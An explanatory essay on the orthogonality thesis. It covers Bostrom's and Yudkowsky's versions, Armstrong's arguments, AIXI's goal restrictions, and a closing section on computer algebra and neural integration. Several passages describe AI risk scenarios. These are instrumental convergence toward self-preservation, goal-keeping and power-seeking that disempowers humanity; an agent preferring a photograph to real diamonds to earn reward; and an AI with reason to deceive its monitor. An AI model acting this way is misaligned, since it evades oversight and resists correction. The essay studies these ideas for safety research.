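# Whether an agent's goals limit the algorithms it can use, and how far intelligence and goals are independent

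## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants can vary independently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and gave it its standard wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal.

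Bostrom deliberately uses strange examples. One agent's only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, another's is to calculate decimal places of pi for ever, and a third's is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. The third, the paperclip maximiser, has become the standard example.

The thesis is a reply to people who expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to become good, selfish, or anything else in particular, whatever its makers do. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives two practical reasons to care. If the thesis is true, people can build a nice AI, but if they fail, the AI will not decide to be nice on its own.

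### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental goals

The thesis uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense. Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which philosophers call instrumental rationality, or being good at getting whatever one wants. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except when they fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis requires only that the man could still be a superb planner. He treats morality the same way. There may be moral facts that would move any fully rational being who grasped them, but an agent could lack the ability to grasp them and still be better at planning than everyone else.

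A critic could object that this definition avoids the problem. Yudkowsky answers that an agent able to build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy) will behave the same way whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. That settles the dispute over the word, but no definition can settle whether an agent can be skilled at prediction and planning without the faculty it leaves out.

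The orthogonality thesis concerns only an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, and not its instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. A paperclip maximiser may have instrumental goals such as getting steel, electricity and a good reputation with its suppliers, but it would drop any of these as soon as they stopped leading to paperclips.

Bostrom makes nearly the opposite claim about instrumental goals. His instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because these are useful for almost any final goal. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants paperclips made next year has a reason to survive until then, even if it doesn't value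 survival for its own sake. Even an agent with a modest goal may seek more resources. If it wants exactly 32 paperclips, it can always use more resources to recheck the count and whether each paperclip meets the specification, as long as checking doesn't sacrifice anything else it cares about.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in the instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will actually pursue those things. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Arguments for catastrophe need a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity.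 This objection to the second claim has less force against a pure paperclip maximiser, which has no scruples to weigh against the money, but it bears on how many real agents will resemble one. The first claim is the one that matters for the relation between goals and algorithms, and Thorstad does not challenge it.

Convergence is also part of the case for orthogonality. Yudkowsky argues that an agent with no love of knowledge need not be a worse scientist than its more curious rivals. If it understands how research leads to paperclips, it will do the research for that reason. Anyone who sees that the agent would do better by studying electromagnetism has found a better plan for making paperclips, and a capable enough agent would find the same plan. He limits this claim to "at least some agent architectures".

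### Four versions of the thesis

"Could in principle" can express several claims of very different strength, and people with good grounds for one sometimes argue as if they had established another.

The existence version is the most cautious: for almost any final goal, some highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible. It is true for paperclips if even one possible design is both highly intelligent and devoted to paperclips, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that anyone who denies this must believe that a society would fail to build an efficient paperclip-making agent even if it badly wanted one and had a million years and huge resources. Bostrom commits himself to little more than this version. He explains in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that this doesn't mean anyone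 could easily build them.

Yudkowsky calls the existence version the weak form of the thesis. His strong form, the no-extra-cost version, is that an agent with a given goal is no harder to create than the goal is to compute. He gives the example of aliens who pay us a fortune for each paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to earn the money. Let U be a rule that scores outcomes, in this case by counting paperclips. The paid human has to work out which policies lead to outcomes with a high U. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to solve the same problem and has no further handicap.

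The strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, since that blind spot would make it less intelligent than the human who is paid to make them. Yudkowsky would also count it as evidence against the thesis if an agent that wanted paperclips found it harder to preserve its goal, or to build successors that shared it, than a benevolent agent would. He doesn't treat this extra trouble as part of the difficulty of making paperclips, which includes only the search for outward actions with outward results.

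The orthogonality thesis allows that some goals are harder to achieve than others. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that wants a cryptographic hash (a scrambled numerical fingerprint) of the quantum state of the universe to equal zero as often as possible. That agent would fail, but so would a human whom aliens paid to try.

In comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed partly about the facts and partly about how much less efficient an agent's goals could make it before the thesis would be false. Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could reach, say, 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with equal resources, and about the same level of technology. Christiano had assumed the thesis required the agent's relative efficiency to approach 100% as systems grow more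 sophisticated. Even if 50% were enough, he thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, though he would then at least say "very likely". He also thought the thesis was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

The interchangeable version concerns the way an agent is put together. Many theorists picture an agent as having a world model, the part that predicts what will follow from its actions, and a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Write P(o | π) for the probability, according to the world model, that policy π leads to outcome o, and U(o) for the utility of that outcome. The agent then looks for the policy with the largest expected utility:

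Σ P(o | π) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The interchangeable version of the thesis is that the same reasoning machinery can serve any goal if a designer changes a single part, which here is U. The designer can replace a rule that counts paperclips with one that counts healthy children, and leave P and the search over policies alone. Armstrong calls the thesis "trivially true" for an agent built this way, but adds that many designs are different, including neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings.

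The existence version requires only that each goal have some possible agent, perhaps a different kind for each goal, whereas the interchangeable version requires a single machinery that works for every goal. A paperclip maximiser whose goal shaped all of its reasoning would satisfy the existence version for that goal but would not support the interchangeable one. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he does not need every design to suit every goal. He concedes, for example, that it would be hard to make AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, care about diamonds in the outside world, because it can care only about what reaches its sensors.

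The last version of the thesis is about likelihood. It holds that among agents people actually build, intelligence is a poor predictor of goals, so P(goal | high intelligence) is close to P(goal). If this is true, learning that a newly built system is superintelligent should hardly change anyone's estimate of the chance that it wants paperclips. The likelihood version would be false if, for instance, nearly all developers wanted systems friendly to humans and found these about as easy to build as any others. A superintelligence would then probably be friendly, although a paperclip maximiser would still be possible.

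People most often slip into this version of the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this to the name, since many readers take "orthogonal" in its statistical sense of "uncorrelated". In an informal poll for the essay, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording evidently affected the answers, so the polls show little beyond confusion. The essay's central point, which does not depend on the polls, is that arguments that an agent is possible have almost no bearing on how probable it is. Bostrom says that an AI with a simple goal such as making paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like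 values, which implies that some goals are likelier than others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also argues against this version, but its argument concerns agents that arise, persist and compete rather than all the agents that could exist.

The terms "strong" and "weak" are also used for a different pair of claims. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, call the thesis strong if more or less any pairing of goal and intelligence works in every environment, and weak if each pairing works in at least one environment. Neither version concerns how difficult a pairing is to achieve. Their counterexample, an agent that rewrites its own goals to deal with powerful rivals, challenges only their strong thesis, as they acknowledge.

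### Exceptions that proponents accept

Armstrong begins his defence of the thesis by conceding that, "taken literally", it is false, because some goals are too complex for the agent. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations, or the processing power to connect them to its decisions. Armstrong extends the point to agents of any ability, since an agent will never get anything done if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult each time.

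Goals about the agent's own intelligence are also a problem for the thesis. Bostrom gives the example of an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for long. Armstrong adds an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, and one that wants to prove the Gödel statement (a true sentence that a given formal system cannot prove) of the more intelligent being it might become. Olle Häggström examines such self-referential contradictions in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). Bostrom kept both qualifications in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 9*.

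The existence version of the thesis is about whether an intelligent agent can have a goal, not whether it can achieve that goal, so it also covers impossible goals. Armstrong thinks that such an agent could have the goal of disproving a basic rule of logic. It would understand what the goal involved and might try to show that logic is inconsistent, as mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

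Yudkowsky allows one more exception to the thesis, for goals that require particular "cognitive algorithms and not just results". His example is the goal of making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips, where how the agent thinks is part of the goal. A simpler example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and also wants no trained neural network to have had any part in designing them. Using one for design would violate this agent's final goal, however good neural networks are at the task, so the goal rules out a whole class of methods.

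So some final goals do restrict which algorithms an agent can use, and a leading defender of the thesis agrees. Ordinary people can have such goals. A chess player, for example, may want to win by her own thinking, and winning with a computer's help would not satisfy her. Bostrom mentions agents whose final goals include not knowing certain facts, or becoming the sort of agent that is moved by compassion. Agents with goals like these care about what happens inside a mind as well as what it produces. In each case, the restriction comes from a part of the goal that mentions the method. If the goal is only to make as many paperclips as possible, this argument gives no reason to think that any algorithm is off limits.

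### Goals and tasks

If a goal like that limits which algorithms an agent can use, it must do so through the work the agent has to do. A task is a piece of that work, a defined problem with inputs and acceptable outputs. One example is factoring a polynomial, where the input might be x² − 5x + 6 and the acceptable output is (x − 2)(x − 3), with the factors in either order. Another is finding the bent paperclips in a photograph of a conveyor belt. An algorithm family is a group of procedures that solve problems in the same general way, such as exact symbolic manipulation, tree search (which explores possible moves and the replies to them) or trained neural networks. A family that does one task well may do another badly or not at all.

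An agent's goals are distinct from its tasks, though people easily confuse them because both describe what the agent is trying to do. The same polynomial may turn up in the design of a paperclip machine and of a hospital ventilator, and the algebra is the same in both. A single final goal also gives rise to many tasks. Bostrom expects a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi to want unlimited physical resources and to deal with threats to itself, so exact arithmetic would be a small part of its work. If he is right about instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals will also have many tasks in common.

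A limit on how an agent can do a task limits which final goals it can have only if the goal makes that task unavoidable and the agent can't adopt a suitable algorithm when the task arises. Both premises could fail for the goal of making paperclips and hold for another goal. If tasks restrict the algorithms an agent can use, it is still an open question whether final goals do too.

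## How a general planner can be given any goal

One way to argue that goals and intelligence are independent is to describe an intelligent agent and point to the part that holds its goal. If a designer can replace that part without changing anything else, the same intelligence can serve the old goal or the new one.

### World model, planner and utility function

The simplest design of this kind combines the world model P, the utility function U, and a planner that applies the expected-utility rule given earlier. P takes the agent's observations so far and a candidate action, and returns the probability of each possible outcome. U takes an outcome and returns a number. The planner takes a list of possible actions, uses P and U to calculate the expected utility of each, and returns the action with the highest.

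Suppose the agent runs a workshop with one batch of steel wire and two machines. The first makes paperclips. The second makes vaccination needles, and some paperclips from the offcuts, but it jams more often than the first.

| Outcome | Probability with paperclip machine | Probability with needle machine | U, counting paperclips | U, counting needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam, no output | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
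| 1,000 paperclips | 0.9 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 300 paperclips and 200 needles | 0 | 0.6 | 300 | 200 |

If U counts paperclips, the paperclip machine has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and the needle machine 0.6 × 300 = 180, so the agent runs the paperclip machine. If U counts needles, the paperclip machine has an expected utility of 0 and the needle machine 0.6 × 200 = 120, so the agent runs the needle machine. Both calculations use the same probabilities and procedure. Even a saboteur who wanted a jam would need these forecasts, and would choose the needle machine because its chance of jamming is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the paperclip machine.

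Replacing U can't make the forecasts worse, because P doesn't take U as an input. Agents with different goals may still come to know different things. An agent that runs the needle machine will learn more about needles, but it will learn by the same rules.

The interchangeable version of the thesis is therefore true of agents with this design. Armstrong adds the condition that U must be part of the program that guides the agent, not just a summary of its preferences. The condition matters because, as he remarks in an early draft of his paper, any agent making a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function. That may be true of a person or a neural network, but a utility function that only describes their decisions is not a component a designer can replace.

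A utility function can express more than a wish for objects. For example, the same draft represents a moral code as a function that returns 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise, which requires outcomes to include the agent's own decisions. A utility function can't express circular preferences, such as preferring paperclips to needles, needles to staples and staples to paperclips, because paperclips would need a higher utility than themselves. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page cited circular preferences as a case where the variety of possible minds is a poor guide to which goals a highly intelligent agent can have. The reply was that a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser would both still be possible if circular preferences were ruled out.

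### AIXI

The three-part design doesn't explain where the world model comes from. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with almost no knowledge of its world, fills that gap. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q for which T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

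The agent acts in numbered cycles, where k is the present cycle and m is the last. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and a reward r. The reward is a number, perhaps +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. "Arg max(aₖ)" means the action aₖ that makes the rest of the line as large as possible, and "max(aₘ)" means the largest value that any action in the last cycle can give. Each Σ(or) sums over every observation and reward the agent might receive in that cycle. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle through the last.

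The last sum is the world model. Each q is a computer program that might describe the agent's world. T, which Hutter writes as U, is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. T(q, a₁…aₘ) is the series of observations and rewards that q produces in response to the agent's actions. A program counts only if it reproduces everything the agent has experienced so far, so AIXI drops it after its first wrong prediction. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so the weight halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. AIXI therefore begins by treating simpler worlds as more likely.

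The alternating max and Σ operations form the planner. It works like a chess program that considers a move, the possible replies and the next move, except that it averages over the replies instead of assuming the worst one. The steps must be in chronological order because the agent can wait for the result of one action before choosing another.

A different goal would replace the sum of rewards in the square bracket. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that a best policy still exists when the replacement is any continuous function of the agent's whole history of actions and observations. "Continuous" means roughly that a long enough initial part of the history determines the function's value as precisely as one likes.

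They also show that without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses. It earns 0 at step 1, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Pressing one step later always earns more, so no policy is best. An agent could still have this goal and earn 0.999999, just below the limit of 1, by pressing at step one million.

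Changing AIXI's goal also takes slightly more than replacing the bracketed term in its formula. Some programs in AIXI's world model stop producing output at some point, so the designer has to decide how to value a history that ends early. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but each time has a one-half chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. If each missing reward counts as 0, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If each missing reward counts as 1 instead, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better policy.

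### From an impossible agent to a possible one

No computer can run AIXI. Hutter calls it "limit-computable", which means that a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's next action, but there might be no way to know when they had settled. He reports that a scaled-down approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The same program could therefore pursue several different rewards, though only in very small worlds. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains in intelligence.

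Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent among those that maximise a reward signal. *From AGI to ASI* defines this precisely as meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Another agent may do better in any particular environment. The average also depends on the choice of T, since a program that is short for one universal machine may be long for another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two choices of T that make AIXI misbehave drastically, and shows that an agent that is optimal under one machine can score close to the minimum under another. These results are a good reason to doubt that AIXI is the most intelligent agent in any absolute sense. But the problem is in the world model's starting assumptions, so it gives no general reason to think that paperclips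 are a worse goal for such an agent than human happiness.

AIXI shows that nothing in the logic of prediction and planning singles out one goal. The existence version needs more than that if "possible" means possible in our universe. Armstrong tries to supply this with a thought experiment in which an agent like AIXI, with its impossible resources, must design an ordinary agent that will pursue the designer's goal in our world. If the designer could succeed, then a suitable ordinary agent is possible, whether or not the designer is. This inference is valid, but the argument depends mostly on whether the designer could succeed. The designer would find the best feasible agent for each goal, and a sceptic can reply that for some goals that agent is not very intelligent.

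Yudkowsky answers that we know of no reason to expect practical versions of happiness maximisers but not of paperclip maximisers. Someone who thinks every AI must come to value all sentient life would have to claim that the enormous calculation can be made practical for that goal alone. Christiano replied in the comments that the only robust argument for the thesis is the one from agents with unlimited computing power, and that this argument does not address efficiency. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a fully general design is too inefficient to be the normal case. AIXI is therefore good evidence against any claim that intelligence as such requires a particular goal, but weak evidence for the version of the thesis that says pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it.

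### Why AIXI cannot want diamonds

Armstrong claimed in a draft of his paper that AIXI and its computable relatives work for any utility function. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximise only a reward that reaches it through its senses. In the published paper, Armstrong makes the claim only for reward signals, and adds that any measurable goal can be paired with such a signal.

The restriction comes from the world model. The three-part design works only if U can evaluate what P returns. AIXI's world model is a collection of programs that all predict observations and rewards but may represent the world behind the observations in completely different ways. One program might track atoms, another fields, and a third quantities that humans have no name for. The programs share no variable labelled "diamonds", so a rule for counting diamonds cannot be applied to all of them.

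This difficulty is behind Yudkowsky's remark about diamonds and AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length. A designer could reward the agent whenever its camera showed a diamond, but a good photograph in front of the lens would earn the same reward. A sufficiently clever agent would prefer the photograph if it were easier to get. Wyeth and Hutter's more general utility functions don't remove the problem, because they are also defined over histories of actions and observations.

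AIXI's architecture therefore restricts its possible goals. It can be given many goals, but all of them are about the agent's own experience or behaviour. This makes AIXI a counterexample to the interchangeable version if "any goal" includes goals about the outside world. It doesn't refute the existence version, since an agent with a different kind of world model might want diamonds. The workshop agent above can want needles because its outcomes already include a count of needles. The restriction would be much more serious if every practical design shared it. Yudkowsky reports that Christiano gives significant probability to something like this, partly because direct functions of sense data may be the only goals that people can adequately supervise in a powerful system.

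### The argument from being paid

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion without relying on any particular architecture, using the example of aliens who pay for paperclips. Which policy would lead to many paperclips is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on why someone asks it. The paid workers would also remember to grow and eat food, because they couldn't make paperclips if they starved.

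A hypothetical agent that carries out whatever policy answers that question doesn't need to believe that paperclips are good or that anyone ought to make them. Yudkowsky connects this with David Hume's observation that statements about what ought to be seem to be of a different type from statements about what is. On Yudkowsky's account, a paperclip maximiser consists entirely of "is" questions, so it can know all the same facts as a moral agent and still act differently.

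Arguments like this may prove too much. If there are so many possible minds that one must want paperclips, perhaps another must be brilliant and believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky admits that the argument from the number of possible minds has this weakness, but sees no obvious equivalent problem for the argument from payment. The three-part design shows why, since a desire for paperclips belongs to U and doesn't affect how the agent counts its wire, while a belief that 2 + 2 = 5 is a fault in P that will make it miscount whatever it wants to make.

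The argument supports the existence version well for any goal that people could make progress on for pay. Yudkowsky also uses it for the no-extra-cost version, which needs the further premise that wanting paperclips for their own sake is no harder than pursuing them for money. A commenter on his page objected that the argument is about how hard goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold. The objection seems right, because the paid humans have ordinary human motives and would stop caring about paperclips when the money stopped. Their success is therefore little evidence about whether a mind could go on wanting paperclips while it learned and modified itself. Yudkowsky has separate arguments that it could, and the no-extra-cost version depends on them.

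### What Armstrong thinks a sceptic must believe

Armstrong tries to shift the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that there is some goal G for which all of the following are true:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being that had goal G and unlimited time, intelligence and resources would fail to design such an algorithm.
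- A highly motivated human society would fail too, even in the million years mentioned earlier.
- A human society that wanted to achieve G itself could not do so (Armstrong treats the society as the algorithm).
- No alien society could do so either.
- No pattern of rewards could train an efficient intelligence to pursue G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", and they do sound absurd when G is making paperclips. But they are less independent than they look, since he says that the later ones all derive from the first. A commenter on his draft also pointed out that the sceptic needs only one goal that no efficient agent can have, and it could be any of an enormous number. That is a much weaker claim than saying that no efficient agent can want paperclips. The list therefore makes the thesis hard to deny for a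 goal that people understand well, but it is much easier to deny that the thesis holds for every goal.

Another commenter doubted the claims about human societies, arguing that very few goals would be acceptable to a society over the long term. In the published paper, Armstrong suggests that a threat could provide the motive. A powerful being might threaten to destroy everyone unless they designed an algorithm with goal G, and promise never to run the algorithm. This could explain why a society would design the algorithm, but it less clearly explains why a society would pursue G itself.

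Armstrong goes further with an argument about oracles, superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world, including what would follow from a decision. If people could build an oracle, they could connect it to an AI of human-level ability with goal G. That AI would query the oracle about the results of various actions and choose whichever was best for G. The combination would be a superintelligence with goal G, in which the oracle in effect supplies P and the weaker AI supplies U. Anyone who rejects this, he says, has to believe that agents with certain goals can predict the future well but would lose that ability if their goals changed.

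If this argument works, it supports something close to the interchangeable version for agents that people might build, since the same oracle could be connected to an AI with a different goal. However, the argument leaves a gap in the planning, because the weaker AI can choose only among actions it thinks to ask about. The combination might therefore have superhuman foresight but only human inventiveness. If the oracle also suggests the actions, it is doing much of the planning, and the argument must assume that planning, like prediction, can serve any goal.

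Armstrong also considers human-level designs with no separate utility function. One combines a capable AI that values its own survival with a simple monitor that threatens to erase the AI unless G makes progress. He compares the AI to a person with a gun to their head, who will do almost anything and is no less intelligent for it. The system would work hard for G, but the AI would want G only as a means to survival and would have a reason to deceive the monitor. Whether G is the system's final goal depends on whether the AI and the monitor count as one agent.

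*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* notes that Armstrong starts with theoretical possibility and then adds the claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on the final goals an agent could have. Armstrong says that, for agents people could build, his arguments make the original thesis more likely but don't prove it, and that he aims to prove only this weaker claim. Even if the weaker claim is true, it doesn't establish the likelihood version, because it concerns what people could build if they tried.

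### The objection from engineering limits

One commenter on Armstrong's draft argues that the thesis seems plausible only because its defenders leave out the physical details. A very powerful AI would probably consist of many parts, and signals between them can't travel faster than light. Light takes more than 40 thousandths of a second to cross a distance equal to the width of the Earth, and in that time a processor that performs a billion steps a second completes over 40 million. Distant parts would therefore have to act for long stretches without communicating, much as people in a society do. The commenter suggests that under some value systems the parts would fail to cooperate or even go to war, and that the few arrangements that work might look a lot like human morality.

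Another problem is that a machine's computing capacity grows with its volume, but its capacity to communicate grows only with its surface area. A machine twice as large in every dimension can do eight times as much computing with only four times as much communication. Any such constraint may favour some goals over others, and another constraint is unlikely to cancel that bias exactly. One comment compares the thesis to the claim that a bicycle and a full-sized aeroplane cost the same to make.

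The comparison works against the no-extra-cost version. If a goal made an agent even slightly less efficient because it took more memory to store or more communication to coordinate, that would contradict this version. The comparison may also weaken the likelihood version, because people tend to build what is cheap. It doesn't weaken the existence version, since bicycles and aeroplanes both exist despite their difference in cost.

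The point about delay could be more damaging, because it suggests that some goals might prevent a large mind from staying unified at all. If every part of a machine has the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips in the universe, the parts may disagree about the facts, but none of them gains by defeating another. Conflict is more likely if each part aims to maximize its own reward. Even then, a designer could let one compact unit make all the decisions and give the distant parts no goals of their own. That machine would react slowly to distant events, and a rival might outperform it, but it could still be far more intelligent than a human. To refute the existence version for some goal, a critic would have to show that pursuing the goal intelligently takes more resources than any physical agent could have, and the comments contain no example of such a goal.

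## Why computer algebra and computer vision use different algorithms

AIXI can use one procedure for every problem only because it has unlimited computing power. In real software, the task can rule a family of algorithms in or out. For example, a program that finds the exact integral of a formula has traditionally had almost nothing in common with a program that finds a cat in a photograph.

### What counts as an answer in computer algebra

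Computer algebra systems such as Mathematica and Maple work with exact formulas. They keep √2 as √2, whereas a numerical program would round it to a decimal such as 1.41421. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) calls guaranteed exact computation the field's "unique selling point".

Indefinite integration is a standard task in computer algebra. The input is a function f, and an acceptable output is a function F whose derivative is f. If f is x·exp(x²), where exp(y) means e to the power y, then ½exp(x²) is acceptable because its derivative is ½ · 2x · exp(x²), which is f. The answer ⅓exp(x²) has only the coefficient wrong, but it is unacceptable because its derivative is ⅔x·exp(x²), which differs from f everywhere except at x = 0.

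The task also limits the form of the answer, because F must be an elementary function, roughly one that a calculus student could write down. In *Impossibility theorems for elementary integration*, Conrad defines an elementary function as one that can be built from x and constants in finitely many steps, using arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and solutions of polynomial equations. Conrad allows complex numbers, so the definition includes sines and cosines, which are combinations of complex exponentials.

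### Proving that an integral has no formula

Without the factor of x, the integrand is exp(x²), which is not the derivative of any elementary function. A search could never prove this, because there are infinitely many formulas to try.

In the 1830s the French mathematician Joseph Liouville found a way round the search. He proved that if an elementary function f has an elementary integral at all, then f can be written as

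f = c₁g₁′/g₁ + … + cₙgₙ′/gₙ + h′,

where the c's are constants and a dash means a derivative. The g's and h have to come from the same stock of functions as f. For exp(x²), that stock contains only fractions whose top and bottom are polynomials in x and exp(x²). The integral is then c₁ log g₁ + … + cₙ log gₙ + h, so the only new ingredient it can contain is logarithms. As Conrad remarks, this is a big advance on having to consider every elementary function as a candidate.

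The theorem gives a simpler test for functions of the form f·exp(g), where f and g are rational functions (one polynomial divided by another), f is not zero and g is not constant. The integral is elementary only if it has the form R·exp(g) for some rational function R. The derivative of R·exp(g) is (R′ + g′R)·exp(g), so R must satisfy R′ + g′R = f. For exp(x²), f is 1 and g is x², and the equation is

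R′ + 2xR = 1.

No rational function R satisfies this equation, and the proof takes two steps:

1. Suppose the denominator of R, in lowest terms, is zero at some number a, which may be complex. Near a, R grows like 1/(x − a)ᵐ for some whole number m of at least 1. R′ grows faster, like 1/(x − a)ᵐ⁺¹, so 2xR can't cancel it. The left side of the equation then becomes infinite at a, but the right side is 1. R must therefore be a polynomial.
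2. Suppose R is a polynomial of degree d. Then 2xR has degree d + 1 and R′ has a lower degree, so the left side has degree d + 1, which is at least 1. The right side is a constant, so the two can't be equal. If R is 0, the equation becomes 0 = 1.

*Liouville's Theorem on Integration in Terms of Elementary Functions* (Churchill, 2006) gives a purely algebraic account of the theory that leads to the same conclusion. The test also shows why x·exp(x²) is easy to integrate: its equation, R′ + 2xR = x, has the solution R = ½.

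In 1968 the mathematician Robert Risch turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, which reduces an integration problem to algebraic problems like the one for R. *What is integration in terms of elementary functions?* (Magner, 2015) describes the resulting algorithms as either producing a formula for the integral or proving that no elementary formula exists.

The function exp(x²) is impossible to integrate only if the answer must be a formula. The area under its curve between 0 and 1 has a definite value, about 1.46265, and adding 1 + 1/3 + 1/10 + 1/42 + 1/216 and so on approximates it. An engineer who needs the area to five decimal places can use this sum even though Liouville's theorem rules out a formula. Accepting a number instead of a formula allows many approximate methods that the original task ruled out.

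### Limits on every algorithm

Risch's method has a gap. It sometimes has to check whether a complicated expression equals zero, for instance before dividing by it. This is easy for sin²x + cos²x − 1, but Daniel Richardson proved in the late 1960s that no algorithm can do it for every expression built from x, rational numbers, π and the logarithm of 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values.

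It follows that no algorithm can always tell whether an elementary function has an elementary integral. Suppose an expression E is either 0 everywhere or equal to 1 on some stretch of the number line. If E is 0 everywhere, then E·exp(x²) is also 0, and its integral is a constant, which is elementary. Otherwise, the product equals exp(x²) on that stretch and has no elementary integral. A program that could always tell whether a function has an elementary integral could therefore decide whether E is zero.

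A neural network running on a computer is also an algorithm, so Richardson's theorem applies to it as much as to Mathematica and gives no reason to prefer one family of algorithms over another. Programs can still succeed on huge classes of expressions and give up on the rest. Classifying every elementary function correctly is an impossible goal, but the existence version of the orthogonality thesis allows an agent to have it as a final goal.

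Other limits concern cost. A Gröbner basis is a replacement for a system of polynomial equations that has the same solutions but is easier to work with. Shafiq and colleagues give this example:

z − x² − y² + 1 = 0, z + x² + y² − 1 = 0, z − x = 0, z − y + 1 = 0.

Adding the first two equations gives 2z = 0. The third then gives x = 0 and the fourth y = 1, so a Gröbner basis for the system is just z, y − 1 and x. But in the worst cases, the computation required by the standard algorithms can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for n variables. That is 16 when n is 2, 256 when n is 3 and over four billion when n is 5. In some systems the basis itself grows about this fast, so no algorithm could write it down quickly.

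### A neural network that integrates

Neural networks can also do symbolic integration well, though most researchers in 2019 would have expected them to be bad at it. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, showed this by treating integration as a kind of translation. They wrote each formula as a sequence with the operators first, so that 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) became + 2 × 3 + 5 2, which needs no brackets. They then trained a transformer, a neural network in which each item in a sequence can draw directly on every other item, to turn the sequence for a function into the sequence for its integral, without giving it any rules of calculus.

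The model learned from 80 million examples from three sources. For the first, the researchers generated random functions, passed them to an existing computer algebra system and kept those it could integrate. For the second, they generated a random function F, differentiated it, and used the derivative as the problem and F as the answer. This takes much less computation than the first method, because differentiation is mechanical. For the third, they used integration by parts to derive new integrals from known ones.

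On 500 problems made by the second method, the network's first answer was correct 98.4% of the time. Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. The network usually took less than a second. It could also produce its 50 best candidates for a conventional program to check. This raised its success rate on second-order differential equations, a harder task, from 43.0% to 81.2%.

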